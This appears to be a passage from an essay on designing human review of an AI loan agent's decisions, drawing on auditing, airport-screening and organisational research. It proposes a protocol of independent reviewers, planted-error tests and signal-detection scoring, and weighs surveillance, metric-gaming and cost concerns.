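A second reviewer adds little if she has a reason to agree with the first. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year field experiment, published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

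The experiment strongly supports changing whom reviewers answer to, in a setting where the old arrangement had encouraged false reports. But it combined independent assignment and pay with repeat measurements, so it can't show how much independence alone would achieve. A bank that moved its reviewers to another department but never checked their work would be adopting only part of what the experiment tested.

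### Asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened

An organisation can test whether a reviewer understood what an agent did by letting her review a completed job, then closing the screen and asking her to reconstruct it. Planted errors show only whether she caught something. For the loan agent, the bank might ask which documents the agent opened, how old they were, whom it emailed and where the debt figure came from, then score her answers against the log.

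The idea resembles a method that Mica Endsley developed for pilots and other operators. The experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator what is going on. The answers measure situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening around her.

At the bank, a reviewer might answer that the agent read the bank statements when it only planned to. That answer would suggest that the reviewer had mistaken the agent's plan for what it did. If a shorter trace display raised reviewers' scores on questions like this, that would be some evidence that it had informed them, and better evidence than a rise in their confidence.

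A good score is a limited measure of oversight. A reviewer might remember that the credit file dated from January and still not realise that this mattered. Memory is also of little use when she can open the log with one click. Before relying on such a test, the bank should check whether people who reconstruct an agent's work well also catch more planted errors, just as Buser and colleagues compared planted images with covert tests.

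### What explanations need from an organisation

Reviewers also have to learn what they can and can't infer from an explanation. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes how organisations work AI into everyday practice, using two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI forecasts when a machine will need attention. Using AI well often required specialists to interpret its output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system.

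Herrmann argues that management's instructions take effect only to the extent that they become part of people's routines, and that those routines grow out of informal conversation as much as formal rules. If this is right, a bank can't make feature attributions useful just by installing them and sending round a manual. Its officers also need time to compare cases and discuss, for example, why a score of 8 points for a new job seemed wrong in one file and right in another.

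The experts who checked AI-marked student answers for Faas and colleagues asked for a clear role, insight into what the AI was good and bad at, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make, or to check borderline grades, rather than check every test.

This research makes a good case that explanations take organisational effort, but it doesn't measure how much is needed to make them useful. Herrmann sorts that effort into eight dimensions and presents the cases as possible variations, not best practice. An organisation could make its own estimate by giving two teams the same explanation, adding a weekly half-hour discussion for only one team, and comparing how many planted errors each team catches.

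### A protocol for the loan reviewer

The refused applicant's file shows how the bank could combine these measures. The numbers below are invented, and the bank would have to adjust them by testing.

1. Who reviews. The reviewer is an experienced loan officer who did not start the agent on this application. Her bonus doesn't depend on how many files she closes, and no letter goes out until she approves it.
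2. Caseload. She handles 60 files in seven hours of reviewing time, or seven minutes each. She changes to other work after about 40 minutes, or sooner if her concentration fades.
3. First judgement. The screen shows the application and its documents but no recommendation. She has to enter the applicant's current debts from the bank statements, along with her own decision. She finds the last car payment in March, leaves out the €9,000 loan, enters €2,000 and chooses approval.
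4. Explanation. The screen now shows the recommendation to refuse, the estimated risk of 31%, and the debt figure of €11,000 beside hers, with the date of the credit file. It shows no written rationale.
5. Escalation. She objects by marking the debt figure, without having to write a report. A second officer gets the file without seeing either verdict. If the two officers agree, the bank follows them. If they disagree, a senior credit officer decides the same day.
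6. Repair. The confirmed error goes to the staff who maintain the system. They look for other applicants with old credit files and change the rule that let the agent use them.

Gaube and colleagues call the sixth step systemic oversight. They say it can change the task, the people or the organisation as well as the AI.

The bank also tests the protocol by including four old applications, whose correct outcomes it knows, among her 60 files each day. Two contain a planted error and two are sound, so the bank can measure false alarms as well as hits. She learns the answer after each one, and no letter goes out for these files. Over 60 working days, she sees 120 of each kind. The table shows her results in one quarter and two ways they might change in the next.

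| | Planted errors flagged (of 120) | Sound files flagged (of 120) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 84 | 12 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Next quarter, version A | 66 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.85 |
| Next quarter, version B | 66 | 24 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Her hit rate falls from 70% to 55% in both versions, but the remedies differ. In version A she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones as well as before but has become reluctant to object, so the bank should ask whether a manager has complained about delays or a new target has come in. In version B she has become worse at telling them apart, so the bank should look at her caseload, her fatigue and whether she still practises without AI. A bank that counted only caught errors might send her on a training course in either case.

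The bank needs to write down the protocol's triggers before the results arrive. For instance, a drop of 15 percentage points in a team's hit rate could automatically reduce its caseload by a fifth until the managers find the cause. If the rate stayed low, the bank would stop using the system for refusals. Chance can move one reviewer's 70% hit rate by about eight points in either direction over a quarter, so a smaller drop would often be a false alarm.

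### Box-ticking, surveillance and gamed measures

A reviewer in a hurry can turn any of these steps into a formality. She might enter "approve" for every file, wait for the recommendation and then change her answer. Herrmann's account of how rules turn into routines suggests that this will happen wherever the official procedure takes longer than the working day allows. Planted errors partly address the problem, because they test whether the review catches mistakes. If reviewers are entering their first judgements without thought, they should catch fewer of the planted errors. The bank then has to shorten the procedure or give reviewers more time, since reminding them to follow it would not make it fit into the working day.

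Planted errors and timed reviews are also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that organisations can reuse the data for performance evaluation. This already happens at airports. Buser and colleagues report that EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. At the bank, a reviewer who fears for her job may hide the tiredness that the protocol is mainly meant to detect.

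The bank can reduce this harm by reporting results to managers by team and showing individual results only to the reviewer and her trainer. The reliability figures support this. If planted loan errors worked as well as planted X-ray images, a reviewer's score, at two planted errors a day, would take about 86 working days to reach the reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for individual consequences, and 193 to reach the stricter level. But team averages can hide one person who misses almost everything, so the bank can't give reviewers complete privacy and also protect every applicant. It could at least agree with staff in advance on the consequences of a low score.

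Reviewers can also raise their scores without reviewing better, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim at it). Loan officers might warn one another about this week's planted files, learn that the old applications use last year's form, or wait before clicking so that their reviews look longer. Including files without errors stops them from scoring well by flagging everything. To detect subtler tricks, the bank needs a separate measure that reviewers can't anticipate, like the covert tests airports use. It could have senior officers reassess a random sample of real refusals from scratch and compare the errors they find with the planted-error scores.

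### Is the protocol worth its cost?

Suppose the bank receives 240 files a day and currently has one reviewer, who costs €300 a day and catches 30% of wrong recommendations. Under the protocol, each reviewer handles 56 real files a day, so the bank needs about 4.3 reviewers. If the reviewers flag 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, second officers have about half a day's extra work. The protocol costs about €1,140 a day more than the current arrangement.

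If the AI is wrong in 5% of files, or 12 a day, the protocol catches about five more errors a day, at roughly €240 each. This is worthwhile if a wrongly refused loan would have earned the bank €900, even without counting the benefit to the applicant. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of files, each additional error costs about €2,300 to catch, so the protocol can stop being worthwhile when the bank replaces its AI with a more accurate one.

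A bank in the second position could send reviewers only refusals, borderline cases and files with old data, plus a random sample of the rest to help it notice new kinds of error. This relies on software to pick the right files, which the bank can also test by planting errors in files the software classifies as safe and counting how many reach a reviewer.

### Can the evidence carry over to AI agents?

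The best field evidence for protocols comes from checks of baggage, mammograms and factory pollution. In the clearest AI experiment, participants spent about 15 minutes choosing food, and the study of agents' plans has contradictory results. The reasons for the measures, such as conflicts of interest and reviewers' need for enough time, probably apply to any kind of checking, but the measures probably won't help AI oversight by the same amount.

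Agents also make some measures harder to carry out. If a bank plants a wrong debt figure at step 4 of an agent's work, the later calculations and the letter have to use it too, or the reviewer will notice an inconsistency that a real error wouldn't have produced. Adding a fake knife to an X-ray image of a bag doesn't require changing anything else in the bag. Recording the reviewer's own judgement first is also difficult when the agent chooses its steps as it goes, because she doesn't yet know what it will find. She can form her own view of the finished application, but not before each of 60 actions.

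Organisations can adopt protocols before perfect studies exist and learn from the way they introduce them. For three months, the bank could give the new caseload to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and keep the rest on the old one, with the same planted errors for both groups. Ten reviewers in each group would see 1,200 planted errors per group, enough to detect a fairly small difference in average hit rates. The bank would learn more about its own loan agent from this trial than from another study of meals.

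The bank's protocols can't govern another organisation's agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents of several organisations interact. In the second kind, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. They also warn that oversight can be overloaded faster than people can intervene. If the loan agent gets its debt figures from a credit bureau's agent, the reviewer can stop the bank's letter from going out, but she can't make the bureau correct its records before other lenders use them. For that, the bank would need an agreement with the bureau about who fixes errors and how quickly.
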